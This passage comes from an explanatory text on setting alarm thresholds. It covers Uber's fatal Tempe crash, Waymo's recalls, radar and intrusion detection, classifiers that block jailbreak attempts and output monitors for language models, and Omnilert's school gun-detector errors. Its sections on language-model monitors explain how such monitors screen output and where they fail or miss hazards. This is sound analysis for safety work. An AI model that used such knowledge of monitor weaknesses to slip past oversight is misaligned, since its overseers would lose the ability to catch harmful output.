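| 5.6 | Vehicle, from radar | None, and not in the car's path | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other, from lidar | Stationary | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane | Continued |
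| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Continued |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Could no longer steer around it; held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | The operator took the wheel at 39 mph |

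The sensors detected the woman in time, and the software tracked her until the crash that killed her, but it never labelled her a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross.

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the pedestrian's earlier positions to predict her path and treated her as a newly detected object. Those positions would have shown that she was crossing, because someone walking at 1.3 metres a second moves about four metres across the road in three seconds, roughly the width of a traffic lane. Even when the label stayed "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough for the software to calculate a movement, it predicted that she would move along the next lane, because vehicles and bicycles usually travel along lanes.

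The NTSB attributes the missing pedestrian label and the wrong predicted path to the absence of a crosswalk and to a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers. The omission resembles a learned prior about location, but here the designers left out the possibility of jaywalking, which was close to giving it a prior of zero. They had reason to include it, since Uber's training course prepared operators for jaywalkers and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them during tests.

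Action suppression probably did less damage than the earlier stages. The last chance to stop within Uber's limits came about 2.1 seconds before impact, when the software still predicted that a bicycle would stay in the next lane. In the final second, the pause mattered less than the limit on how quickly braking could increase, which was meant to keep the ride smooth. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact instead of pausing, but its braking had increased by only 5 m/s² each second, it would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 35 mph, compared with the actual 39. With the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber later adopted, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

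The system relied on the operator to catch what the software missed. The operator had looked down towards a phone 23 times in the last three minutes, and looked down again six seconds before impact for about five seconds. The software gave no alert when it began holding back the brakes, and the alert it eventually gave came too late to be useful. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for doing too little about complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The operator had completed that route 73 times with the software driving. Five months before the crash, Uber had finished replacing its two-person crews with single operators. They faced much the same problem as Mackworth's volunteers at the clock, who had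 to watch for a rare signal over a long period.

### What Uber changed, and the cost of braking sooner

The crash happened early in the development of automated driving, and Uber had changed much of the system before it returned to public roads in December 2018. Uber removed action suppression and let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision, not prevent it. The updated software kept an object's earlier positions when it relabeled the object, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Uber also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that detected when the person in the driver's seat looked away.

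In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The engineers were trying to prevent this crash, so replaying it is a weak test of how the software would handle a different unusual pedestrian.

Uber also began leaving Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It had been off during automated driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The car slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software recognised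 an emergency. A second system helps most when its filters differ from the first's, because it may then act on an obstacle that the first discards.

Removing filters can cause needless hard braking, which risks rear-end crashes. Suppose a fleet meets one real emergency every 100,000 miles and its software detects a false one every 1,000 miles. Without a pause for checking, the cars would brake hard 100 times without cause for each real emergency. If one in 100 of those stops led to a rear-end crash, the fleet would have one such crash for each real emergency. That might be acceptable if braking for the real emergency saved a pedestrian's life, but not if it only avoided a dented bumper. Other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents recorded before the Tempe crash, though the NTSB does not attribute those crashes to false alarms.

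Uber reported no increase in needless hard braking after it removed the pause. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Uber was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The braking needed to stop within a given distance rises with the square of the speed, so stopping for a false obstacle at that distance takes about 3.2 times as much braking at 45 mph as at 25 mph.

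Designers can reduce this problem by having the car brake gently while it checks. Slowing from 45 mph at 3 m/s² for one second brings the car down to about 38 mph. Its stopping distance at 7 m/s² then falls from 29 metres to 21, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up. If the alarm is false, the passengers have felt only a mild slowdown. Gentle braking can therefore have a lower threshold than hard braking, as could the order to send up bombers, because commanders could still recall them.

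### Waymo's school buses and floodwater

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, so it cannot rely on an operator to handle a sudden emergency. When it finds a safety defect, it files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo owns its cars, so a recall usually means updating their software or restricting where they drive.

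NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a case in which one part of the software overrode another's correct response. Waymo's cars would stop, or begin to stop, for a school bus with flashing lights, then drive on before the bus had finished loading or unloading. A feature designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles moved the car on when it calculated that the car might be in the way. No collisions resulted, but the cars received 12 citations.

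The feature was already present but did not cause this behaviour until an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' actions. The change led the software to wrongly classify the car as blocking a bus. A filter that works well can therefore become dangerous when engineers change an earlier stage. Testing the new prediction method on its own might not have revealed the problem, because the danger came from how the planner used the predictions. Waymo's remedy was to prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way.

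In the flooding recall, the car's response was too weak. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as a tendency on faster roads to "slow but not stop" for such water. Gentle braking is useful while the software checks a hazard, but the car continued without establishing that the water was safe.

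Such a rule may reflect a learned prior. Most water on roads is shallow, so a system that had learned from ordinary driving would have a low prior for a dangerous flood. Designers might also have given more weight to the risk of stopping on a fast road. Both explanations are inferences, since Waymo left the form's cause field blank.

Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. The restrictions are a sensible stopgap because they make the cars less likely to encounter a flood. However, they depend on predicting where floods will occur, and they do not improve the cars' response to an unexpected one.

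### Closed freeway lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how Waymo's cars also drove into freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

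The filing gives two possible faults, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and failing to recognise the construction zone. It joins them with "and/or", so it does not establish how often each occurred. The first is a filter after detection: a car might register the cones and still cross them because the planner rated another freeway hazard as more dangerous. The second is an ordinary recognition failure. The Phoenix cases seem to belong there, because Waymo reported that those cars did not recognise the closure signs.

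A learned prior could contribute to either fault. Closed lanes probably make up a tiny share of the freeway driving from which such a system learns, so it may underestimate the chance that a lane is closed. But the filing does not name a prior as the cause, and a badly chosen penalty for entering a closed lane would have the same effect. Suppose this penalty is 50, and staying in the current lane has an expected penalty of 10 because of a possible hazard ahead. If the planner puts the chance that the coned lane is closed at 10 percent, entering it has an expected penalty of 5, so the car goes in. At the correct figure of 90 percent, the expected penalty is 45 and the car stays out. But if the designers had set the penalty for entering a closed lane at 10 instead of 50, the expected penalty would be only 9 even with the correct probability, and the car would still go in. Because either fault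 sends the car into the closed lane, an observer could not tell them apart from its path alone.

Waymo's June update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down is a graded response, though doing so unnecessarily on a freeway can also be dangerous. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave its remote staff more scope to help a car that had entered one. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

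The fix did not last. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Those three followed another software update on 6 November, which was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Wilkins also quotes an official description of the later fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which suggests that recognition was still part of the problem.

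California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. It cited three cars that had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame and another that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the construction zone entries to 5 November. Before the cars can return, Waymo must provide evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo told ABC News that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. The company also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

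Later that month Waymo issued two recalls covering 4,488 vehicles each. One concerned closed lanes, and as an interim remedy Waymo kept the cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent one. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had fixed before filing. As with the school buses, the car had to stop and then keep waiting until it was safe to go.

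### How a safe average can hide a dangerous gap

Waymo's overall safety record is very good. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Rivers also cites the company's figure of 95 percent fewer serious crashes.

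Those figures can be correct even if the cars are worse than people in a rare situation. Suppose human drivers would have 1,000 injury crashes over a certain distance, five of them in closed freeway lanes. Cars with 82 percent fewer would have 180. If the cars were ten times as likely as people to have an injury crash in a closed lane, 50 of their 180 crashes would happen there and 130 elsewhere. The overall reduction would still be 82 percent because the cars would do much better in ordinary driving, where nearly all the human crashes happen.

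An injury count also leaves out near misses, such as the reported entries into closed lanes, which injured no one but could have killed a worker in the vehicle's path. The autumn incidents also happened after the period Waymo analysed.

Shared software makes rare failures more likely to cluster. When one person misreads a row of cones, the next driver may well read it correctly, but cars running the same software are likely to repeat each other's mistakes. This may be why five Waymo cars entered construction zones in Phoenix on one day and seven did so in the Bay Area on another. A fleet can therefore have fewer crashes than human drivers in a typical month and still be more likely to have several at once when conditions change.

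The ban protects road workers, but its effect on total injuries is less certain. If Waymo's cars are also much safer than human drivers on freeways, passengers who switch to human-driven cars will face more risk. The 82 percent figure is not specific to freeways, so it cannot establish whether Waymo's cars are safer there. A better comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers would cover only freeway driving and count entries into closed lanes as well as crashes.

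## Setting the threshold of an automatic monitor

An automatic monitor raises alarms by itself, so somebody has to choose its threshold in advance. Waymo's engineers do this for their cars, and other engineers do it for programs that monitor computer networks, school cameras or the output of language models. They can base the threshold on how much harm missed hazards and false alarms each cause, or they can set a limit on false alarms and catch as many hazards as that limit allows.

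### Costs or a false-alarm budget

The cost-weighted rule used earlier for the engine hub needs a prior and an estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Without these, the threshold can still be set from a limit on the false-alarm rate. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, for a given false-alarm rate, a test achieves the highest hit rate by reporting a hazard whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a fixed value, which the limit determines. With d′ at 2 and false alarms limited to 1 percent of harmless cases, the threshold is x = 2.33, and the monitor catches 37 percent of hazards.

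Radar engineers have to limit false alarms while the background noise changes. Under the standard model of receiver noise, a fixed threshold that gives one false alarm in a million readings gives one in a thousand if the noise power doubles. A constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) radar therefore measures the noise at neighbouring distances and sets the threshold at a multiple of the average. If it averages 16 neighbouring readings, the multiple has to be about 22 to keep false alarms at one in a million. A multiple of 14 would be enough if the engineers knew the noise exactly, so estimating it makes the radar somewhat less sensitive.

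The method works badly when the neighbouring readings contain more than noise. If one of the 16 comes from an aircraft whose echo is 100 times as strong as the noise, the average rises to about 7 times the noise and the threshold to about 158 times. The radar then misses a second aircraft nearby with an equally strong echo. Engineers reduce this problem by leaving the strongest neighbouring readings out of the average.

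A false-alarm budget helps with rare hazards because a mistaken prior cannot make the threshold stricter. If a classifier's odds are all too low by the same factor, engineers who set the threshold from its scores on harmless cases cancel the error, even if they don't know about it. But this does not correct for a prior that depends on place. The pedestrian classifier described earlier gave the same blurry shape a far higher score on a city street than on a motorway, so with one threshold for all images, nearly all the alarms would come from streets. A separate budget for motorways would lower the threshold there, much as CFAR sets a separate threshold for each part of the radar's view.

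A false-alarm budget also implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and that judgement changes with the base rate. When d′ is 2 and 1 case in 10,000 is a hazard, a 1 percent budget is right if a miss is about 700 times as bad as a false alarm. When 1 case in 100 is a hazard, the same budget is right if a miss is only about 7 times as bad. A budget is therefore most defensible when nobody can estimate the base rate, or when the limit is real, such as a team that can check only 50 alarms a day. The cost-weighted rule is better where the base rate is well known and someone can defend a figure for how much worse a miss is, as in screening for a common disease. Designers who use a budget can still calculate the ratio it implies for a plausible range of base rates and ask whether they would defend it.

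### Why false alarms dominate

When real hazards are rare, a monitor that flags only 1 in 1,000 harmless cases can still produce mostly false alarms. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson showed this in 1999 for software that detects intruders on a computer network. He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions that leave ten records each. A detector that catches all 20 and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 also flags about 1,000 harmless records, so only 2 percent of its alarms are true. Even with perfect detection, the false-alarm rate must fall to 1 in 100,000 before two-thirds of the alarms are true.

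The hit rate affects the share of alarms that are true much less than the false alarm rate does. If the detector catches 14 of the 20 records instead of all of them, and still raises 10 false alarms, that share falls from 67 to 58 percent. A vendor's claim to detect 99 percent of attacks is therefore a poor guide to how often the people answering the alarms will find a real attack.

Requiring several coincidences before an alarm prevents fewer false alarms than it seems to. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that checks 1,000 facts about each person, such as places visited and payments made. An innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching a suspicious pattern on each fact. The chance of matching on 15 facts chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But if the system flags anyone who matches on *any* 15 of the 1,000, the chance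 of flagging an innocent person is about 1 in 4,400, or about 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people.

Raising the requirement from 15 matches to 20 would reduce the expected number of false alerts in that city to below one. It would also miss every real suspect with 15 to 19 matches, and Pollanen's analysis does not count misses. The example is therefore a good reason to distrust the figure of 3 in 10³⁵, but it does not show how well the system could work with a better threshold.

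### More evidence instead of a looser threshold

A monitor that misses too many hazards can use a looser threshold or gather more evidence. Suppose each look at a case has a d′ of 2 and errors are independent across looks. Adding the log likelihood ratios from n looks gives a combined d′ of 2√n, because the distance between the curves grows with n while their spread grows with √n. The table uses the cost-weighted threshold for a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a miss that counts as 1,000 false alarms. Total cost is per million cases, in units of one false alarm.

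| Independent looks | Combined d′ | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 44% | 1.6% | 1 in 360 | 71,700 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 73% | 1.3% | 1 in 180 | 40,300 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 92% | 0.5% | 1 in 55 | 12,700 |

With one look, the monitor could catch 92 percent of hazards only if its threshold was loose enough to flag 28 percent of harmless cases. With four looks, it catches the same share of hazards while flagging about 0.5 percent of harmless cases.

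How the monitor combines the looks also matters. If it applies the one-look threshold to each of two looks and raises the alarm when either exceeds it, it catches 69 percent of hazards with 3.2 percent false alarms. If it requires both to exceed the threshold, it catches 19 percent. Adding the evidence from the two looks before applying the threshold catches more hazards than the first rule, with fewer false alarms, because two readings that each fall just short can together be convincing.

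These gains depend on the looks having independent errors. If the errors in any two looks have a correlation of 0.5, four looks have a combined d′ of about 2.5, less than two independent looks would give. Even an unlimited number of such looks could only match two independent ones. Four frames from one camera in fog have correlated errors because the fog obscures all of them.

Looks can also share a prior. Suppose the prior odds of a hazard are 1 to 9,999 and each of four independent looks multiplies those odds by 100. Together, the looks raise the odds to about 10,000 to 1 in favour of a hazard. But if each look comes from a classifier that has already included the prior in its score, each score is a probability of about 1 percent. A monitor that takes a vote then counts four answers of "no hazard". One that multiplies the four sets of odds includes the prior four times and puts the chance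 of a hazard at about one in 100 million. Engineers can avoid this by removing the prior from each score, combining the evidence, and putting the prior back once.

That correction does not help when all the looks come from a model that cannot recognise the hazard. If the model cannot recognise one hazard in five, four looks catch about 74 percent of all hazards instead of 92 percent, and further looks cannot raise the figure above 80 percent. Qian proves a stricter version of this limit for a specialised system and the detector that guards it. If both receive the same simplified view of a task, and a fatal task looks exactly like a safe one in that view, the detector lets the two through at the same rate. A detector that allows 95 percent of the safe tasks also allows 95 percent of the fatal tasks that look the same. Moving the threshold changes both rates together, so the detector needs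 information that the simplified view leaves out to tell the tasks apart.

### Stopping early and checking in stages

Taking four looks at every case is wasteful when nearly all cases are harmless. During the Second World War the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a way to stop as soon as the evidence is clear enough. His sequential test adds up the log likelihood ratio after each look. It raises the alarm if the total reaches an upper limit, declares the case harmless if the total reaches a lower limit, and otherwise takes another look. The limits are approximately

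upper limit = ln(hit rate / false-alarm rate)

lower limit = ln(miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate))

If each look gives a monitor only weak evidence, with a d′ of 0.5, a test with a fixed number of looks needs 64 of them to catch 92 percent of hazards at a 0.5 percent false alarm rate. For the same error rates, Wald's sequential test has limits of about 5.2 and −2.6 and needs roughly 20 looks on average for a harmless case and 37 for a hazard. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer looks on average. The saving again assumes that the looks are independent. Some cases also take much longer than the average, so a car approaching a pedestrian needs a rule for what to do when time runs out.

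Wald's test repeats the same kind of observation, whereas a cascade starts with a check that takes little computation and sends only the suspicious cases on to one that takes more. Paul Viola and Michael Jones made this design popular with a face detector in 2001. If each of ten stages passes 99 percent of the faces that reach it and 30 percent of everything else, the whole cascade finds about 90 percent of faces with a false-alarm rate of about 6 in a million. The first few stages reject most of the image.

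The early stages of a cascade need loose thresholds, because a later stage cannot recover a hazard that an earlier one has discarded. The 99 percent figure also applies only to familiar hazards. If the first stage rejects 30 percent of a rarer kind, the cascade can catch at most 70 percent of that kind, however good the final stage is. Checking a random sample of the rejected cases is a partial remedy, since it can reveal such a gap.

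Companies that run AI systems already monitor them in stages. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), fast classifiers screen conversations as they happen, slower ones examine what the fast ones flag, and other monitors periodically review the logs. People still find much of what these monitors miss. In an analysis of generative AI cloud services that the paper cites, people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. These were service incidents, many of them presumably ordinary faults, so the figure doesn't measure how often monitors miss dangerous behaviour. It does suggest that operators should make it easy for users to report what a monitor has missed.

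### Graded responses

An alarm need not trigger the most drastic response. The Air Force could send up bombers and recall them, and a car can brake gently while it checks an obstacle. Each possible response has its own threshold. Moving up to a stronger response is worthwhile when the probability of a hazard exceeds

extra cost of the stronger response / extra harm it prevents if the hazard is real

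Suppose a monitor oversees a machine that could cause a loss of 1,000 units. Stopping the machine loses 1 unit and prevents the whole 1,000-unit loss. Slowing it loses 0.03 units and prevents a fifth of that loss, while escalating to a person who can intervene loses 0.3 units and prevents four-fifths. The last two columns are for one look with a d′ of 2 and a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Response | Worthwhile above a probability of | Hazards that get at least this response | Harmless cases that get at least this response |
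|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 1 in 6,700 | 79% | 11% |
| Escalate to a person | 1 in 2,200 | 60% | 4% |
| Stop | 1 in 290 | 22% | 0.3% |

If stopping were the only option, it would be worthwhile when the probability of a hazard exceeded 1 in 1,000, and the monitor would respond to 44 percent of hazards and stop 1.6 percent of harmless cases. With graded responses, it responds to 79 percent of hazards and needlessly stops only 0.3 percent of harmless cases. Overall loss falls by about 16 percent. Graded responses lower the threshold for the first step and raise the threshold for stopping, because escalating already prevents most of the harm.

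The example understates the benefit, since slowing down also gives the monitor time for another look, and a person may notice something new. A monitor for an AI assistant could also ask the user what a request is for, which takes little effort but helps less against someone who is prepared to lie. Slowing down only helps if someone or something then resolves the doubt. Waymo's car slowed for floodwater but drove on without doing so.

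### How people respond to false alarms

When a monitor escalates to a person, that person also has a threshold for responding. Someone who has answered a hundred false alarms has a learned prior, often an accurate one, that the next alarm will be false, and may respond more slowly or not at all. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue.

In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss and colleagues gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About nine in ten students answered roughly the same percentage of alarms as were true. This is a poor strategy when the alarms all look alike, because if one is worth answering, they all are. A student who answers a random quarter of them misses about three-quarters of the real problems.

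Christopher Bonafide and colleagues found a similar pattern in a children's hospital in 2015, using 210 hours of video of 36 nurses. No action was needed for 87 percent of the alarms about patients in intensive care and 99 percent of those on an ordinary ward. Nurses responded more slowly when they had heard more of these alarms in the previous two hours. The study did not randomly assign nurses to noisy shifts, so those who heard more alarms may also have had more work.

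False alarms do not always have this effect. In 2009 Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 warnings to American air traffic controllers that two aircraft might come too close. About 45 percent were false, and controllers left more warnings unanswered at centres with more false ones. But the researchers found no evidence that controllers at those centres ignored true warnings or answered them late. Controllers could see the traffic themselves, so they did not have to rely on the warning alone, and they had often changed an aircraft's course before it sounded.

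A threshold that looks best in theory may therefore be too low in practice. In the running example, lowering the threshold from 2.15 to 1 raises the hit rate from 44 to 84 percent and the false-alarm rate from 1.6 to 16 percent. If people who used to answer every alarm now answer only half, they act on 42 percent of hazards, down from 44, and receive ten times as many false alarms. They may also switch the monitor off, which reduces its hit rate to zero. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reported in November that Hempfield Area High School had disabled its detector because it kept mistaking everyday items for weapons.

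### Monitors for language models

Monitors for language models check the output repeatedly as the model writes, so they have to keep false alarms low over whole conversations. If each check has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a harmless answer with 100 checks has a 63 percent chance of triggering at least one. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to limit false alarms over the whole output. At each step, a second model, the verifier, scores how likely the output is to be safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a cut-off.

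To choose the cut-off, Schirmer and colleagues run the monitor on n safe examples and take the most sensitive setting for which

[n/(n + 1)] × observed false-alarm rate + 1/(n + 1) ≤ the limit

With 999 safe examples and a limit of 1 percent, at most 9 examples may trigger an alarm. The added 1/(n + 1) allows for the chance that the examples were unusually easy. The false-alarm rate in use, averaged over possible sets of examples, then stays within the limit however good or bad the verifier is. A stricter version keeps the rate within the limit for all but a small chosen share of possible sets, but it usually needs more examples and catches fewer failures.

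They compared both versions of the simple monitor with more elaborate monitors that use sequential tests, on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations. False alarms stayed within the limits, except that one elaborate monitor exceeded the 5 and 10 percent limits on the weaker of two mathematics models. The simple monitors caught about as many failures overall, and did so earlier. In mathematics, they flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, while the sequential monitors caught more wrong solutions but much later.

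The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of test. The monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset with a verifier trained for the task, but fewer than 80 percent in another with a general-purpose verifier. Replacing the mathematics verifier with the model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra computation, cut the hit rate near the 30 percent limit from over 90 percent to about 50 percent, although the false-alarm guarantee still held.

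The guarantee also covers only cases like the safe examples. If a chatbot gains a new group of users with different habits, the monitor's false-alarm rate can exceed the limit. The limits in that comparison ran from 5 to 50 percent, far too loose for a popular chatbot. In 2025 Anthropic reported results for a set of classifiers that block help with dangerous weapons. In its own tests, they cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 percent and refused an additional 0.38 percent of ordinary conversations. A later version, published in January 2026, refused 0.05 percent. It used a cascade, in which a light classifier screened every exchange and passed only suspicious ones to a classifier that needed more computation.

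The difference between those rates is large in practice. Suppose that 1 conversation in 100,000 is a real attempt to get such help and the classifiers catch 95 percent of them. In 10 million conversations, they stop 95 of the 100 attempts. They also refuse about 38,000 harmless conversations at the 0.38 percent rate, or 400 for each attempt stopped, compared with 5,000 at the 0.05 percent rate, or 53 for each. To guarantee a limit of 0.05 percent with the method of Schirmer and colleagues, a company would need at least 1,999 safe examples, none of which triggered an alarm.

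A limit on false alarms does not adjust when the possible loss grows, for example because a new model could help with a more destructive attack. By Qian's argument, the miss rate should then fall in proportion. With a 1 percent false-alarm budget and independent looks that each have a d′ of 2, six looks bring the miss rate below 1 percent, eight below 0.1 percent and ten below 0.01 percent. Each tenfold cut in the miss rate therefore takes only about two more looks. However, ten copies of the same verifier would not count as ten independent looks.

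### A missed gun and a bag of Doritos

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that searches footage from a school's existing cameras for guns. In 2025 the software had one serious miss and one serious false alarm. On 22 January a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then killed himself. The school had the software, but it raised no alarm before the shooting.

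The school district and Omnilert explain this differently. According to NewsChannel 5's account of an injured student's lawsuit, a district spokesman said the gunman "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read". Omnilert told WPLN News that the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one of those cameras was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at a different part of the room. Shortly after the shooting, Omnilert's chief executive told Gizmodo that the weapon was not visible.

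If Omnilert is right, the software received no evidence of the gun, so no threshold would have helped. The school needed better coverage, just as a radiologist needs to look at the right part of the image. If the gun was in view but far away, it may have filled too few pixels to produce strong evidence. A looser threshold might then have caught it, while also flagging many more phones and umbrellas as guns. Omnilert points out that the same camera later detected police officers' guns. This shows that the software was running, but not that it could have recognised a handgun at the gunman's distance. The district has since added the software to more cameras and installed a second detection system, both of which address coverage.

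On 20 October, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, when Omnilert's software flagged him. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 the district's safety staff and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23. In the students' account, which Simpson (2026) retells in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, eight officers came, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four boys.

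The Baltimore Banner reports the findings of a state inspector general's investigation. The software had responded to the position and angle of Allen's hand as well as the bag. The principal had opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the image, which can hide the cancellation notice, and saw the notice only after calling for help. Fifteen people had received the alert. The district says that most staff on such lists receive alerts only for awareness, but the principal could act on this one without going through the safety office.

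Omnilert's system is a cascade in which reviewers check the software's flags. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the initial flags, and that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts it passed to the district required a call to the police. Fewer than about 1 flag in 2,500 therefore justified a call. Matthews cautions that the rest were not all mistakes, since some showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. But the figures show how much the system depended on its reviewers. The later stages worked at Kenwood, where reviewers cleared the boys 17 minutes before the police arrived, but the alarm bypassed them.

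The students' lawyers say that the software gave a 90 percent probability of a gun. If so, that figure is hard to reconcile with how few alerts needed the police, although alerts with such high scores may have been right more often than the rest. A classifier trained on equal numbers of images with and without guns would give 90 percent to an object whose appearance is nine times as likely if it is a gun as if it is not. If 1 in 100,000 of the objects it examines is a gun, the real probability that this one is a gun is about 1 in 11,000. A principal who sees "90 percent" without a correction for how rare guns are has a strong reason to call the police.

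A stricter threshold might have prevented the Kenwood alert, but it would also have made another miss more likely. Sending unverified alerts only to the people who verify them would have prevented the police response without affecting the hit rate. A call from the principal to the safety office would have done the same, and that easy first step should come before an armed response.

There is also some evidence that such systems find real guns. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) reports that a detection system in one district identified six guns. Whether that is a good record depends on how many guns the system missed and how many false alarms it raised.

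### Who bears the errors and who sets the threshold

Missed detections and false alarms both harm students. Escalante died in a shooting that the software did not detect, and Allen is now in therapy, according to his grandfather. The students said that one of the officers at Kenwood thanked the boys for not running, which "would have been a real problem". A false alarm therefore takes up police time and also creates a risk that an armed response goes wrong.

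Omnilert designs the software, and its staff decide which flags to pass on. The districts decide which cameras to cover and who receives the alerts, and the police decide how to respond. Omnilert may lose contracts after a missed gun, while most false alarms do it little harm, so it has a reason to prefer a low threshold. School officials have a similar incentive, since they would have to explain why they ignored a warning if a shooting followed. Lawsuits may partly correct this imbalance. The student injured at Antioch sued Omnilert in May 2026 over the missed gun, and the four Kenwood students sued Omnilert, the county, and school and police officials in November over the false alarm.

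A single threshold for everybody can still produce more false alarms for some people than for others. In Pollanen's example, an innocent person has five chance matches on average. Someone whose neighbourhood is under closer surveillance might have 7.5. That 50 percent increase makes a false alert about 45 times as likely, because the threshold lies far out in the tail of the distribution. A false alarm can also be more dangerous for some people than for others. All four Kenwood boys are Black, and Simpson reports that they feared one false move could get them killed. The inspector general found no bias in the software, which detects objects and does not take race into account. Allen's grandfather still believes race played a part, and asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Auditing the software's threshold would not settle that question, because the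 principal made the decision after the software raised the alert.

Besides damages, the Kenwood students want a court order barring the county and its schools from using the system until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*. None of those demands concerns the software's own threshold. The Maryland Center for School Safety (2025) is studying how public middle and high schools across the state should detect weapons and rapidly report them to the police, and plans to complete its recommendations in December 2026. Faster reporting helps when the gun is real, but at Kenwood a slower route to the police would have given the principal more time to see the cancellation.

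## Measuring the miss rate for hazards that hardly ever occur

A school district that installs a gun detector wants to know what share of guns it misses. If nobody brings a gun to school for a year, the district can measure how often the software raises false alarms but not how often it misses a gun. Testers have several ways to estimate a miss rate without waiting for disasters, and each has a weakness.

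Accuracy is almost useless here, because a detector that never raises an alarm can score higher than one that finds many of the hazards. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.99 percent of the time, while the detector from the earlier tables that catches 44 percent of hazards is right only 98.4 percent.

### What a run without misses proves

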